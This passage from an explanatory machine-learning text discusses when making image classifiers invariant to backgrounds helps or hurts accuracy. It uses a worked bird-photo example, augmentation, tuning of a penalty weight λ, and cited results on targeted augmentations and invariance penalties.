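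Backgrounds can help even when they have no such direct connection with the animal. Suppose one photograph in five is too dark to show the bird, both classes are equally common, and the background matches the class 80% of the time. A classifier that recognises every visible bird and ignores the background is 90% accurate. One that uses the background only for the dark photographs reaches 96%. If the background matches only 20% of the time in a new region, the second classifier falls to 84%. Invariance to the background therefore lowers accuracy by six points in the first region and raises it by six in the second, so its value depends on where the classifier will be used.

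Plain augmentation again keeps more of the information. With one randomly chosen background added per photograph, the background still fits the class in 65% of the dark training pictures. The classifier becomes less confident about these pictures, but its predictions stay the same, so its accuracy remains 96% in the first region and 84% in the second.

Edits can also preserve useful information. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) pastes animals from wildlife cameras only onto backgrounds from cameras that have recorded the same species. This scored 36.5 on data unlike the training set, about the same as the 36.7 for pasting within the same country, which suggests that matching backgrounds by species preserves information about habitat.

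To find out whether invariance is the wrong requirement, a practitioner can train with several values of λ and compare accuracy in several environments. If a smaller λ gives higher accuracy in all of them, the penalty is probably removing useful information. The practitioner can also look at the images that only the classifier with the larger λ gets wrong. If the object is dark, small or partly hidden in most of them, the background was probably useful. The two-point drop in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs after training on the CGN's images may be partly due to losing useful background information.

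A finite λ is often a reasonable compromise. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an exactly invariant classifier can use only variables that Z doesn't affect. If Z is the lighting and it changes every pixel, a constant classifier may be the only one that is exactly invariant. A moderate penalty can reduce the dependence on lighting without making the classifier constant. Veitch and colleagues applied the matching penalty to a language task, and it raised worst-group accuracy considerably with only a small loss in overall accuracy. When they made the penalty too strong, the classifier gave every input the same answer and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.
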